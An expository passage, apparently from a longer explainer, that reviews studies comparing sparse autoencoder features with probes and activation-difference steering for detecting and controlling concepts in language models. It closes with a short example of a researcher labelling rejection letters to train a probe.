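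Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on 113 detection tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. They simulated a researcher who tries several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data. When they added probes built on SAE features, the researcher chose one for 14 tasks, but average performance on new data fell slightly. SAE probes also did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce, one answer was much more common than the other, or some training labels were wrong.

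This is expected because an SAE only approximates the model's activations, which means it can lose information about a concept but cannot add any.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defend SAEs. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a feature that was active on posts with that tag and inactive on others. Steering with features chosen and labelled this way worked almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, although prompting was still better.

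Better labels may explain some of this improvement, but the selection of features mattered too. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each collection of posts. These features steered the model better than randomly chosen ones even under their original Neuronpedia labels. The method also needs text that people have tagged with the concept, and a team with such text could train a probe on it.

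*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and recommends starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. For controlling what a model writes, it recommends first trying directions computed from the model's ordinary activations. In a benchmark it cites on controlling the language a model answers in, difference in means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

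An SAE is more useful when nobody can name the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most of the negative results concern known concepts, while SAEs have done well at discovering unknown ones. For example, researchers have used them to find which concepts in a headline predict how many readers engage with it. A probe can't answer that question until somebody suggests a concept to test. Lamsiyah and colleagues also see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers can reuse one set of features for many questions.

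AK doesn't need a dictionary to answer the question about rejection letters. At ten seconds per letter, AK could sort 1,000 letters into rejections and others in less than three hours and train a probe on them the same day.
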